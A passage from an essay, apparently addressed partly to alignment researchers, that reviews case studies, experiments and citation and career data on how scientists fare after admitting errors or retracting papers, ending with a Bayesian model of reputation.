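A colleague who wanted to use the open data and code from Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's makeup study in a workshop alerted them to a mistake. Their statistical model left out "random slopes", terms that allow an effect, such as that of testosterone, to vary from one woman to another. Leaving them out tends to produce too many false positives. Jones and DeBruine investigated for a couple of days, found that their key effect was no longer significant, and immediately asked the journal for a retraction. Sharing their data and code had made the mistake easier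 to find. It had also made staying silent riskier, because anyone else who downloaded the files might have noticed it.

Pamela Ronald, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Davis, told a conference about errors in two of her papers before the journals had retracted them. The papers claimed to identify a bacterial protein that the rice immune system recognises, but a mix-up in the labelling of bacterial strains had undermined the results. The Scientist's *Self Correction* reports that listeners gasped, though praise followed as word spread. The announcement warned specialists early, but people who had missed the talk still needed the formal retractions. Her team identified the correct protein in 2015.

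Kate Laskowski had just joined the faculty of the same university, largely on the strength of papers that used spider data from a collaborator, Jonathan Pruitt. In 2019 she learned of unexpected duplicate values in one of the datasets. She investigated, concluded she could no longer trust the data, and retracted three papers. The Center for Scientific Integrity describes the data as fabricated and says 19 of Pruitt's papers have been retracted. Pruitt denied the accusations and threatened critics with legal action.

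Laskowski's case is weaker evidence about admitting error, because the error was not hers. Colleagues could see that someone else had supplied the bad data, so they could respect her for retracting without having to forgive a mistake. For the same reason, she would not have met the Loss-of-Confidence Project's entry rules. Even so, she later said she had thought the retractions might end her career.

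### Asking for a correction and getting a retraction

These authors may be unusual in telling their stories so publicly. Fanelli and his colleagues looked for more ordinary cases by interviewing 14 scientists, most of them in northwestern Europe, who had retracted papers for honest errors between 2010 and 2015. Most had asked the journal only for a correction, and the editors had decided on a retraction.

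If a voluntary retraction is one that the authors request, most of these 14 cases don't qualify. The authors voluntarily reported the error, but somebody else decided what to do about it. This weakens the third premise, because an author who reports a modest error to a journal may end up with a retraction, which people associate with fraud. An author who foresees this has a reason to say nothing.

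The interviewees also described slow procedures and poor communication with journals, and all of them had worried about their reputations. Yet in Retraction Watch's *Authors who retract for honest error say they aren't penalized* (2017), Fanelli says they were surprised to find no negative consequences. Some had received praise. The sample is tiny, and scientists whose careers had suffered may have been less willing to talk.

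### The Ctrl-Z Award

In spring 2026 the Center for Scientific Integrity, the parent organisation of Retraction Watch, launched the Ctrl-Z Award for people who correct their own work. According to Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*, candidates must have identified a substantial error in their own published work and taken meaningful steps to correct the record. A correction may be enough, without a retraction. The junior category is for graduate students and people within five years of their doctorate, and the senior category is for everyone else. Each winning person or team receives $2,500.

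Smith won the first junior award and Laskowski the senior one. The judges, Dorothy Bishop and Jennifer Byrne, have both published extensively on research integrity, and they also gave Ronald a special commendation. One of the prize's two donors is related to one of the honorees, but the Center says the donor took no part in the selection.

Candidates cannot nominate themselves, so the prize favours people whose colleagues know and admire what they did. Winners' experiences therefore can't show how corrections usually turn out. The $2,500 is little compensation for a lost career, but the publicity may be more useful because it gives other researchers an example to follow and someone to contact. Strand wrote that she had "no model to follow", and Smith that she had often wished she could talk to someone who had been through a self-retraction. Scientists at nonprofits and research-focused companies,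 where many alignment researchers work, are also eligible, although it is unclear whether a forum post would count as published work.

### The reform movement's own retraction

In September 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by several leaders of psychology's reform movement. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) had reported on four laboratories that tested one another's new findings. Its 17 authors included Brian Nosek, the head of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who had helped run the Beatles experiment. When the paper came out in November 2023, the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* said that replications of 16 discoveries had found effects averaging 97% of the size in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. The figure in earlier projects had been about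 50%. The authors credited practices such as large samples and preregistration.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) that the project originally set out to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon could make its effect decline in later studies. The authors had not planned replicability as the main outcome, and they had not preregistered the analyses of it, although they claimed in the paper that these were preregistered. According to *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the critics emailed the authors, who were responsive but a week later still could not say whether a matching preregistration existed.

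The editors attached a warning to the paper on 11 December 2023 (UNSW Business School, 2024) and retracted it on 24 September 2024. In the notice, they cited the misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and the selection of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". In 2011, Nelson and his co-authors had warned psychologists about much the same kind of selection.

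The computer scientist Jessica Hullman was a reviewer in the journal's investigation and explained on a statistics blog why she supported retraction. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Hullman (2024) argues that the paper was inconsistent about what counted as an original discovery. Sometimes it meant the effect in a small pilot study, and sometimes the effect in the larger confirmatory study that followed. A confirmatory study already repeats the pilot, so a replication that matches it shows that two careful studies agree, but gives little information about how many new ideas survive their first serious test.

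The authors wrote that they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). They agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the editors' other concerns. Some of them posted a history of the project online. One of the two critics replied in a comment on Hullman's post that this had not been an embarrassing mistake. The critic said the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and had withheld or played down results that did not fit its conclusion.

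Outsiders found the problem, and the editors decided to retract the paper after investigating for more than seven months, so this was not a voluntary retraction. The authors could have acted sooner, since two reviewers, including Loss-of-Confidence Project founder Tal Yarkoni, had asked about the missing details of the pilot studies before publication. But the editors had seen the same reviews and published the paper anyway.

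Authors can resist much harder than this. In 2010 *Science* published a paper describing bacteria that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) counts eight published critiques and two failed replications. The journal did not retract the paper until 2025, and the authors still objected. Protzko and his co-authors conceded an important point within a year. Even so, their team included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, and it did not correct a false statement about its own preregistration until critics noticed. Having 17 authors may have made this more likely, since each could assume that somebody else had checked.

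The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog where Hullman wrote, thinks the paper was held to a higher standard than most. He commented that unsupported causal claims and missing preregistrations are so common that journals applying this standard consistently would retract "zillions of papers every month". If he is right, the case illustrates Willén's objection to using retraction for questionable research practices, because readers may wrongly infer that unretracted papers are sound. The authors could have published a disclosure statement listing which analyses they had planned and which they had chosen after seeing the data. Readers would then have had the most important facts within weeks of the critics' first email instead of ten months later.

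## How observers judge scientists who admit being wrong

The fourth premise is that admitting an error does authors less harm than they fear. Interviews like Fanelli's with authors who retracted papers may miss those whose careers suffered. Experiments avoid this problem by asking participants to rate a fictional researcher. Each participant reads a short story, randomly assigned, in which the researcher either admits to having been wrong or does not. If the two groups rate the researcher differently, the admission is the likely cause.

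Several of these experiments measure epistemic trustworthiness, or how far people trust someone as a source of knowledge. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced a questionnaire for it that gives separate scores for expertise, integrity (following the rules of science) and benevolence (meaning well). Someone who admits a mistake looks less careful but more honest, so their expertise score can fall while their integrity score rises.

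The results also depend on how the error comes to light. In a prompted admission, the author concedes an error that someone else has exposed, when the only alternatives are to dispute the criticism or decline to comment. An unprompted admission discloses an error that nobody else has noticed. Most of the experiments tested prompted admissions, but the errors in the first premise, which authors know about and readers do not, call for unprompted ones.

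### After a failed replication

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists. About half thought of a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest thought of a prominent finding by someone else. All of them then imagined that an independent laboratory had tried to replicate the finding on a large scale, failed, adjusted the methods and failed again. The replicators published the failure and blogged that the effect was probably a false positive. In one version, the original author replied online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other, the author doubted the replication and still thought the effect was real.

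Participants answered 15 questions about the author's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage. Those who imagined that the finding was their own expected an average of 2.87, while those who judged another scientist gave 2.24. In the second group, authors who admitted being wrong scored 2.09 and authors who refused scored 2.38, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Admitting error most improved opinions of the original study (2.04 against 2.55), which included suspicion that the author had used questionable research practices. It made no significant difference to the author's social reputation, which included whether participants would want to collaborate with the author.

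The scientists who imagined their own failed replication expected about the same damage whether they admitted being wrong (2.85) or not (2.90). They seem to have feared the failure more than the admission. The one sign that they feared admission itself was that they expected it to make colleagues more suspicious of their other work, while participants judging someone else were, if anything, less suspicious of an author who admitted being wrong. This contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but Fetterman and Sassenberg ran five such tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real contrasts, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 12%.

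The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 is the main evidence that scientists exaggerate the danger of admitting error, but the two groups answered different questions. People who imagined their own finding predicted what "other scientists would" think, while people judging someone else reported what "I would" think. If participants described themselves as more forgiving than they are, the gloomier predictions could be accurate. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought they should give. They also recruited heavily through Twitter, which may have overrepresented supporters of the replication movement. Those supporters could be right that their colleagues would judge more harshly than they do themselves.

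The comparison between admitting and refusing is sounder, because both groups of judges answered the same questions. Fetterman and Sassenberg's results show that admitting is better than refusing once a replication has failed. But they had no neutral condition, so their results don't show whether an author who admits ends up better or worse off than before.

A failed replication can itself damage a scientist's reputation. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, gave working adults and students a news article about an attempt to replicate a psychologist's work. In both groups, people who read that the attempt had failed thought much worse of the psychologist than people who read that it had succeeded. The psychologist's gender made no difference. A successful replication improves a researcher's reputation, so this difference overstates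 how much a failure hurts compared with no replication attempt.

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) told 4,786 US adults that "Researcher X" had found an interesting result and published it, then asked them to rate X's ability and ethics as a neutral starting point. Participants rated X again after each of eight possible events. When another researcher failed to replicate the result, X's ratings fell slightly to moderately, and they fell further if X criticised the replication. If X instead agreed that the original result might be wrong, both ratings rose above the starting point. They also rose if X ran a new study to find out why the results differed.

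In both cases, X's ethics rating improved more than it did when another researcher successfully replicated the result. So participants gave X more moral credit for responding well to a failure than for being right. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

Ebersole and colleagues mention Matthew Vess, a psychologist who behaved much like the cooperative version of X. After two researchers reported two failed attempts to replicate one of his findings, the journal's editor invited Vess to write a rejoinder. He declined, supported the decision to publish the replications, and called the researchers' interpretation fair and reasonable. Ebersole and colleagues find it hard to imagine that this hurt his reputation, although they did not measure it.

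In 2025 Fetterman and colleagues published five experiments, with 2,420 participants, in the journal *Public Understanding of Science*. Fickman's University of Houston news release, *Common*, describes one in which 500 people read about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. The scientist either admitted being wrong, maintained that the effect was real, or declined to comment. Participants rated the scientist who admitted being wrong higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence than the scientist who gave either of the other responses. The scientist who declined to comment was staying silent about a failure the public already knew about.

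In these experiments, admitting an error increased trust in the scientist but did not reliably increase trust in science as a whole. Fickman, however, reports that admission increased public trust in science and, to some extent, support for funding it. Part of the difference may come from the statistical technique of mediation analysis. Admission raised trust in the scientist, and people who trusted the scientist more also tended to trust science more. Researchers can find this indirect link even when people who read the admission do not, on average, trust science more than people who read something else.

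A scientist who admits an error may keep the public's respect even if news of the error makes people doubt the scientist's field. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues review earlier experiments in which reading about failed replications reduced people's trust in psychology and explaining the field's reforms did not restore it. If people had trusted the field too much, their loss of trust is reasonable and does not justify hiding errors.

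### When nobody else has noticed

If Julia Strand had kept quiet about her programming error, her readers would not have known about it, so they would not have thought less of her for refusing to admit it. Comparing admission with refusal therefore reveals little about what an author in her position stands to lose by admitting an error.

Suppose that an author loses A in reputation by admitting an error and E if somebody else exposes it, and that the probability of exposure is p. The expected loss from silence is p × E, so admission is better for the author's reputation only if A is less than p × E. In experiments on prompted admission, exposure has already happened, so p is 1. If an author sees a one-in-ten chance of exposure, admission is better only if it does less than a tenth as much damage as being caught. If admission does no damage or improves the author's reputation, it is better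 at any chance of exposure, however small. This calculation leaves out conscience and the benefit to other researchers, which the fourth premise is not about.

Ebersole and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. In two of their scenarios, Researcher X privately failed to replicate X's own result, with no outside critic involved. The table shows how far ratings moved from the starting point, in standard deviations, and includes a successful outside replication for comparison.

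| What happened after X published the result | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated it | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on without trying to replicate it | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Measured from the starting point, publishing the failure raised X's ratings by 0.26 for ability and 0.44 for ethics. Comparing the second and third rows would exaggerate the benefit, because participants knew that X had dismissed a failed replication, and in real life X's colleagues would not know this. To them, X would look like any researcher who had published an interesting result. The smaller gains are still encouraging, because they mean that A is negative.

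The last row is a reason for caution. Participants initially knew only that X had published an interesting result. Most researchers then move on, but when participants read that X had done so, they lowered X's ability rating by half a standard deviation. They rated X worse for this than for dismissing a failed replication. Perhaps reading about it made them consider something they otherwise would not have. Psychology researchers were more forgiving of X for moving on, perhaps because they do it themselves. The same participants also rated all the events, so they could compare a conscientious X with a careless one, which people who come across a real correction can seldom do.

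X also had to run and publish a failed replication, not just admit an error, and participants may have admired the extra work. Researchers who only remember that they tried several analyses and reported the best one have no new study to offer.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) avoided some of these problems by showing each version of the story to a different group. In its first experiment, 337 German-speaking participants read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg. Romberg volunteered either that an old study of his had methodological weaknesses and was probably not quite right, or that it had none and was probably right. Participants who read the self-criticism rated his integrity and benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a six-point scale. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of his expertise or the credibility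 of his future research.

The interviewer also asked Romberg about reforms such as sharing data and registering plans in advance. Participants rated his integrity and benevolence more than a point higher when he intended to adopt some or many of these reforms than when he rejected them. Ratings did not differ significantly between some and many. Participants seem to have cared more about how he would work in future than about what he thought of one old study, although they read about the reforms last, just before rating him.

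Romberg's admission was unprompted, but the alternative was an explicit denial, so participants could have preferred the self-critical Romberg only because the other one sounded arrogant. Altenmüller and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a neutral version, in which another fictional psychologist described an earlier study without saying whether he doubted it. They analysed ratings from 288 people for this part.

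| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Denied having doubts | Did not mention doubts | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Willingness to engage with the research | 3.42 | 3.90 | 3.92 |

Expressing doubts did not differ significantly from saying nothing on any of the four measures, while denying doubts lowered all of them. The benefit of self-criticism in the first experiment may therefore have been mostly a penalty for overconfidence. Ebersole and colleagues' findings were more favorable to honest authors, but this result still supports the premise. If the three groups were about the same size, the figures make it unlikely that expressing doubts lowered the psychologist's perceived expertise by more than about 0.2 points.

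However, the psychologist's doubts were mild. He said he regarded the old results as preliminary and that there might be scientific reasons why they no longer applied. Many scientists would say this about any study, and it is a much weaker admission than telling readers that a programming error had reversed the finding. Altenmüller and colleagues also excluded people who misunderstood what he had said, including 105 in the first experiment. This is good practice when testing the effect of a message, but real colleagues sometimes skim an interview and remember only that there was a problem with somebody's work.

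*Sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists and public support for science*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that scientists who share their failures on social media make a better impression on the public. But a scientist can describe a failed experiment or a rejected application without withdrawing anything that other people have relied on, so the finding is only loosely relevant to published errors.

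### Evidence that admission can hurt

A 2016 experiment by Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme is the best-known evidence that admitting an error has a mixed effect. In the experiment, a science blogger overstated a claim, and either the blogger or somebody else pointed out the mistake. Later researchers summarise the result differently. Altenmüller and colleagues report that people rated the blogger lower on expertise, but higher on integrity and benevolence, when the blogger admitted the error than when the blogger did not. Glessmer (2024), in *Revisiting the Hendriks et al. (2016) trust model*, reports that the expertise rating fell whoever pointed out the mistake, while integrity and benevolence rose only if the blogger did.

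According to Glessmer, the blogger looked less expert because readers had learned of a mistake, and admitting it did no extra harm. This is reassuring for someone whose mistake is already public, but less so for an author whose error is still private and who could avoid looking less expert by staying silent. Admitting the error would make that author seem more honest but less competent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what other people need from the author. A colleague who wants to build on a result may value honesty most, while a panel choosing someone to run a difficult project may care more about competence.

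Altenmüller and colleagues suggest why readers saw the blogger, but not Dr Romberg, as less expert after the admission. Romberg attributed his doubts to what he had since learned about methods, which implied that he had become a better scientist. The blogger had corrected a careless overgeneralisation, and readers may have expected more of them. If this is right, authors can limit the damage by explaining what they have learned since making the error. This works only if the explanation is true, and it suits errors that came from a naive theory or an outdated statistical method better than typing mistakes.

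Fetterman and Sassenberg summarise experiments that Robert Cialdini and his colleagues ran in the 1970s, in which a person gave way during a brief argument. Onlookers judged people more harshly if they admitted they were wrong, but their persuader judged them more favourably. Onlookers may have thought them weak because the arguments were short and they put up little resistance. A scientist who concedes after studying a large replication is in a different position. Still, someone who concedes in public usually has more onlookers than opponents, so a critic's warm response may be a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

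People also seem to respond better to a general description of a scientist as humble than to the scientist's specific admissions. In five studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues examined intellectual humility, which includes recognising that one's beliefs might be wrong. People trusted scientists more when a description presented them as intellectually humble. But Kowatek's *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help* (2024) reports that people trusted research less when scientists stated the limits of their methods or results. Lowering that trust is partly the purpose of such a statement. If an author says that a finding is unreliable and readers rely on it less, the correction has worked, but it will appear as a loss on a measure that combines trust in the author with trust in the finding.

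Scientists can also lose trust when they change their public position, even if they made no mistake. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in scientific projections could raise public support at first, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. The public may not distinguish a reversal prompted by new data from an admission of error, especially if the scientists had at first sounded certain. The results suggest that how much trust scientists lose by revising a claim depends partly on how confidently they first made it.

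The clearest evidence that an unprompted correction can reduce trust comes from journalism. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) story about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State group. In a second set of tweets, participants saw the CBC retract the story, an outsider question it, both (in either order), or neither. The table shows how each of the other four groups differed from the group that saw neither, on four-point scales.

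| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The CBC lost trust by retracting a story that nobody else had questioned. It also lost more trust by retracting in response to criticism than by not responding at all. Retracting first did not help, since the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. With these figures, silence would be better for the outlet's reputation than admission, even if criticism were certain. Fetterman and colleagues found the opposite for scientists who declined to comment.

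The outsider's tweet was a weak form of exposure, though. The outsider asked why the CBC had relied on such a source, while the CBC admitted in its retraction that the reporting had fallen short of its standards. Of the participants who saw neither, 63% thought the central claim was accurate. Criticism alone reduced this to 53%, and retraction alone to 19%. So the retraction did far more to convince people that the story was false, yet it reduced trust by less than twice as much as the criticism did. A critic with proof might have reduced trust in the CBC more than its own retraction did.

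People may also judge a news outlet differently from a scientist. The trust question was whether the CBC would report the news fully, accurately and fairly, which combines competence with honesty, so a retraction could have lowered the score even if it made the outlet look more honest. Audiences may also expect scientists to revise their conclusions but expect news outlets to check stories before publishing. Even so, trust fell by only 0.11 points on a four-point scale, and an author who cared about readers might accept that loss for such a large improvement in the accuracy of their beliefs.

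### Who is judging, and what the author admits

Alignment researchers, like psychologists, depend mainly on the opinions of colleagues, employers and funders. The experiments with the general public are larger and often better designed, but the 281 scientists surveyed by Fetterman and Sassenberg and the 313 researchers surveyed by Ebersole and colleagues more closely resemble the people whose opinions matter. Neither sample was representative. Both consisted mostly of psychologists, who were surveyed when replication was the main controversy in their field and would have known which answer reformers approved of.

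Researchers may also respect someone without expecting that person to do well. Ebersole and colleagues asked participants to compare a scientist who produces boring but certain results with one who produces exciting but uncertain results. By wide margins, researchers considered the boring scientist better and more ethical but thought the exciting one was more likely to get a job, keep it and win acclaim. If hiring committees behave as these researchers expect, an author who withdraws an exciting finding could gain colleagues' respect and still lose the job that the finding would have won. Ratings can't establish whether this happens, but records of citations and careers can at least show what happened to real authors.

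An average rating can also hide the opinion that matters most. If nine members of a department admire a candidate's honesty but the tenth, who chairs the hiring committee, thinks the candidate is careless, the average will still be high. Fetterman and Sassenberg raise related questions they did not test, such as whether a junior scientist would suffer more than a professor, and whether previous failed replications would change how colleagues react. Colleagues who see a scientist's first admission as honest may see a pattern of errors by the fourth.

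The biggest gap is that none of these experiments tested how colleagues respond when an author confesses to p-hacking, a confession that appears in seven of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements. In most of these stories the scientist concedes that an effect is probably not real, or that a study had weaknesses, which readers can put down to bad luck or to the methods of the time. Fetterman and Sassenberg found that such an admission made colleagues less likely to suspect questionable research practices, presumably because it made the author seem honest. But an author who confesses to p-hacking confirms that suspicion.

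## What retractions do to careers, and when admission pays

Unlike ratings of a fictional researcher, citation and publication records show what happened to real authors. But these records mostly cover retractions, the most severe kind of correction, and come largely from biology, medicine and chemistry. They also mix authors who reported problems themselves with authors whom someone else caught, and honest mistakes with invented data.

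### Citations to an author's earlier papers

Economists have measured damage to reputation by counting citations to the papers an author published before a retraction. Those papers stay the same when a journal retracts a different one, so if other scientists start to cite them less than comparable papers, it is probably because they trust the author less. Citations to later papers would be a poorer measure, since an author who has lost funding or staff may produce worse work.

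*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations to the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year, relative to similar papers by other people. Citations did not fall significantly when the authors had reported the error themselves, but only 21.9% of the retractions were self-reported.

This is weaker support for the fourth premise than it appears, because authors choose whether to report an error, and their choice depends on what they did. People who fabricate data rarely turn themselves in, so the self-reported group contains few frauds and would lose fewer citations than the other group even if readers gave no credit for coming forward. Self-reported errors may also be smaller or easier to explain. A fair test would compare errors that authors reported with equally innocent errors that outsiders found. Because self-reported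 cases were only about a fifth of the total, a modest loss among them could also have gone undetected.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) came closer to a fair test by separating honest mistakes from misconduct. The study compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had at least one retraction with 759 who had published in the same issues of the same journals. It determined the cause of each retraction by manual review of the notice and other public documents. In one honest mistake, researchers analysed a butterfly's genes, thinking they were a dragonfly's.

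Scientists may also stop citing an author's earlier papers because they have lost faith in the subject rather than the author. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues found that related papers lost 5% to 10% of their citations after a retraction. The study of medical faculty therefore left out any paper on the same narrow subject as the retracted one. Lu and colleagues instead traced each author's work by following self-citations outward from the retracted paper, a method that tends to miss separate lines of research. Part of their 6.9% may therefore come from a loss of faith in the subject.

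Even with those papers left out, Azoulay and colleagues found that authors with a retraction received 10.7% fewer citations a year to their earlier work than the comparison group. The gap showed no sign of closing over the following ten years. The gap was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after an honest mistake. Azoulay's team calls this difference significant at the 5% level, but that holds only for a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

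The 8.2% is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 15%, but it suggests that scientists do lose something for honest mistakes. This is consistent with the finding of Lu and colleagues, because outsiders discover many honest mistakes. If reporting a mistake protects authors, the 8.2% could be an average of a larger loss for people whose mistakes others found and little or no loss for people who reported their own. If it doesn't, both groups lose about 8%. Azoulay and colleagues did not separate honest mistakes by who reported them, so their data can't show which is true.

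They divided the scientists by eminence, measured either by total citations or by total funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows how far annual citations fell for the top quarter of the sample and for everyone else.

| Standing before the retraction | After an honest mistake | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Everyone else by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
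| Top quarter by funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Everyone else by funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Eminent scientists lost much more after misconduct than after a mistake. Other scientists lost nearly as much for a mistake, so they seem to have got little credit for being honest. But the groups were small and the estimates are imprecise, and the statistical tests clearly support only the difference among eminent scientists.

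One possible reason is that retraction notices are vague, which Azoulay and colleagues attribute partly to fear of legal action. Newspapers report on famous frauds, but hardly anyone explains an obscure scientist's retraction. If this is the reason, an author who has made an honest mistake would do well to publish a clear account of it rather than leave the explanation to the journal.

Counts of citations to a researcher's earlier papers also leave out some of the harm. In 1987 the NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher with about 200 publications, for serious misconduct. He resigned from his university post, found another, and was still doing research in 2014, but he never received NIH funding again.

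### Who leaves science

Azoulay and colleagues studied only established faculty, so their figures don't cover doctoral students and postdocs. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Jin, Jones and colleagues compared senior and junior authors of the same retracted paper. The senior authors were mostly unharmed, but their junior co-authors often lost a great deal, and some of their careers ended abruptly.

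This fits the fears of the doctoral students and junior co-authors in the Loss-of-Confidence survey. However, Jin and colleagues removed self-reported errors from their sample, so they measured what happens to junior researchers when nobody on the team reports the error. Their result is a good reason to fear being on a retracted paper, but it doesn't show that junior researchers suffer as much when they report the error themselves.

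*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed a much larger group. Makovi and AlShebli's own experience of a retraction inspired the study. The team linked the Retraction Watch database to publication records, which gave them a sample of 14,579 researchers who had written 4,578 papers that journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. They counted researchers as having left publishing if they stopped publishing entirely or began a gap longer than any that 95% of comparable scientists ever have.

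About 16.5% of the 14,579 authors with a retraction, or 2,400 people, left in the year of the retraction or the year before. They make up 45.9% of the authors who had left by 2020. Memon and colleagues word their summary loosely enough that readers could take the 45.9% as a share of all authors with a retraction.

Even 16.5% is too high an estimate of the damage, because many of these people would have left anyway. On average they had been publishing for only two and a half years and had fewer than five papers. Many doctoral students stop publishing when they graduate. More than a third of the 2,400 stopped in the year before the retraction, and some of them may have left before they knew it was coming.

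To allow for this, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with scientists who had similar early careers but no retraction. The authors with a retraction still left sooner. In a separate statistical model, their chance of leaving in any given period was nearly six times as high after the retraction as before it. That figure is probably inflated, because authors had to stay in science long enough to publish the paper that was later retracted, so almost nobody in the data could have left before then. The matched comparison avoids this problem because both scientists in each pair published in the year the retracted paper came out.

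Careers seem to survive an honest mistake only somewhat more often than fraud. Among authors who were still publishing shortly before the retraction, the figures imply that about 15% left around that time if the cause was a mistake, compared with 19% for misconduct and 21% for plagiarism. These rates don't adjust for seniority or anything else.

Memon and colleagues also found that authors were more likely to leave when their retraction drew more attention online. In the matched sample, the gap between authors with and without a retraction widened as attention rose. However, only about 3% of those authors, or roughly 80 people, had a retraction that attracted a lot of attention. The pattern is reversed in the unmatched data, where highly noticed retractions made up 4% of cases among those who stayed and 2% among those who left, probably because established scientists attract more attention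 and are less likely to leave. The evidence that publicity does harm therefore depends on a small group. Most authors also have little publicity to fear, since three-quarters of the retracted papers drew no online attention in the six months before or after the retraction.

Authors who carried on publishing after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators over the next five years, and found more new ones, than similar scientists without a retraction. This held whether the authors or the journal had led the retraction. The collaborators they kept were on average less senior and less productive than those of the comparison group, but among authors who had made a mistake there was no significant difference in quality. Memon and colleagues suggest that peers may see an author who retracts as a person of integrity, or may want to show support. Another explanation is that the authors with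 the fewest supporters had already stopped publishing, so they weren't in the comparison.

### Reputation as a probability

Azoulay and colleagues found that misconduct hurts eminent scientists most, while Jin and colleagues found that retractions hurt junior authors most. Both results can fit a simple model that Azoulay and colleagues use to interpret their data.

In the model, every scientist is either reliable, meaning both careful and honest, or unreliable. Colleagues can't see which. A scientist's reputation, p, is the probability that colleagues assign to the scientist being reliable. Retractions happen to both types, but they happen α times as often to unreliable scientists. This α is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' rule, the scientist's reputation after a retraction is

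p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Suppose p is 0.7, so that out of 100 scientists with this reputation, 70 are reliable and 30 are not. If unreliable scientists have four times as many retractions as reliable ones, the 30 have the same number of retractions as 120 reliable scientists would. The probability that a scientist with a retraction is reliable is therefore 70 / (70 + 120), or 0.37. If unreliable scientists have only 1.2 times as many retractions, the probability is 70 / (70 + 36), or 0.66.

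An α of 1.2 might represent an honest mistake, which almost anyone can make, and an α of 4 suspected misconduct. Both values are illustrations, not estimates. The table applies them to three reputations.

| Reputation before | After, if α = 1.2 | After, if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Colleagues who are almost certain that someone is reliable put a retraction down to bad luck, but the same retraction does much more damage when they are unsure. If they thought a professor was reliable with probability 0.95 and a postdoc with probability 0.70, a shared retraction with an α of 4 would lower the professor's figure by 0.12 and the postdoc's by 0.33. Jin and colleagues found this pattern of larger losses for the less established author.

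As evidence becomes more damning, the greatest loss shifts towards people with higher reputations. If a retraction proved beyond doubt that its author was unreliable, that author's reputation would fall to zero however high it had been, so eminent scientists would lose the most. This matches the study of medical faculty, in which eminent scientists suffered most from clear-cut fraud.

Colleagues may not be drawing the right conclusions, though. If misconduct reveals more about a scientist's reliability than a mistake does, and eminent scientists are more reliable, misconduct should account for a noticeably smaller share of their retractions. It accounted for about the same share in both groups, 38% among the most cited scientists and 42% among the rest. Azoulay et al. suggest that colleagues may overestimate how much misconduct reveals, hear more about frauds by famous people, or avoid citing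 a disgraced scientist as a punishment. An honest author could suffer from similar misjudgments, since reputation depends on what colleagues infer, rightly or wrongly.

### Adding the decision to come forward

In the model, a retraction simply happens to an author, and colleagues learn nothing from who reported the problem. The extension that follows is an illustration and does not come from Azoulay and colleagues. It supposes that a reliable author who finds an error is β times as likely to report it as an unreliable author who finds one. The two pieces of information then pull in opposite directions. The error suggests that the author is unreliable, and the report suggests the reverse. An author's reputation after reporting an error is

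pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

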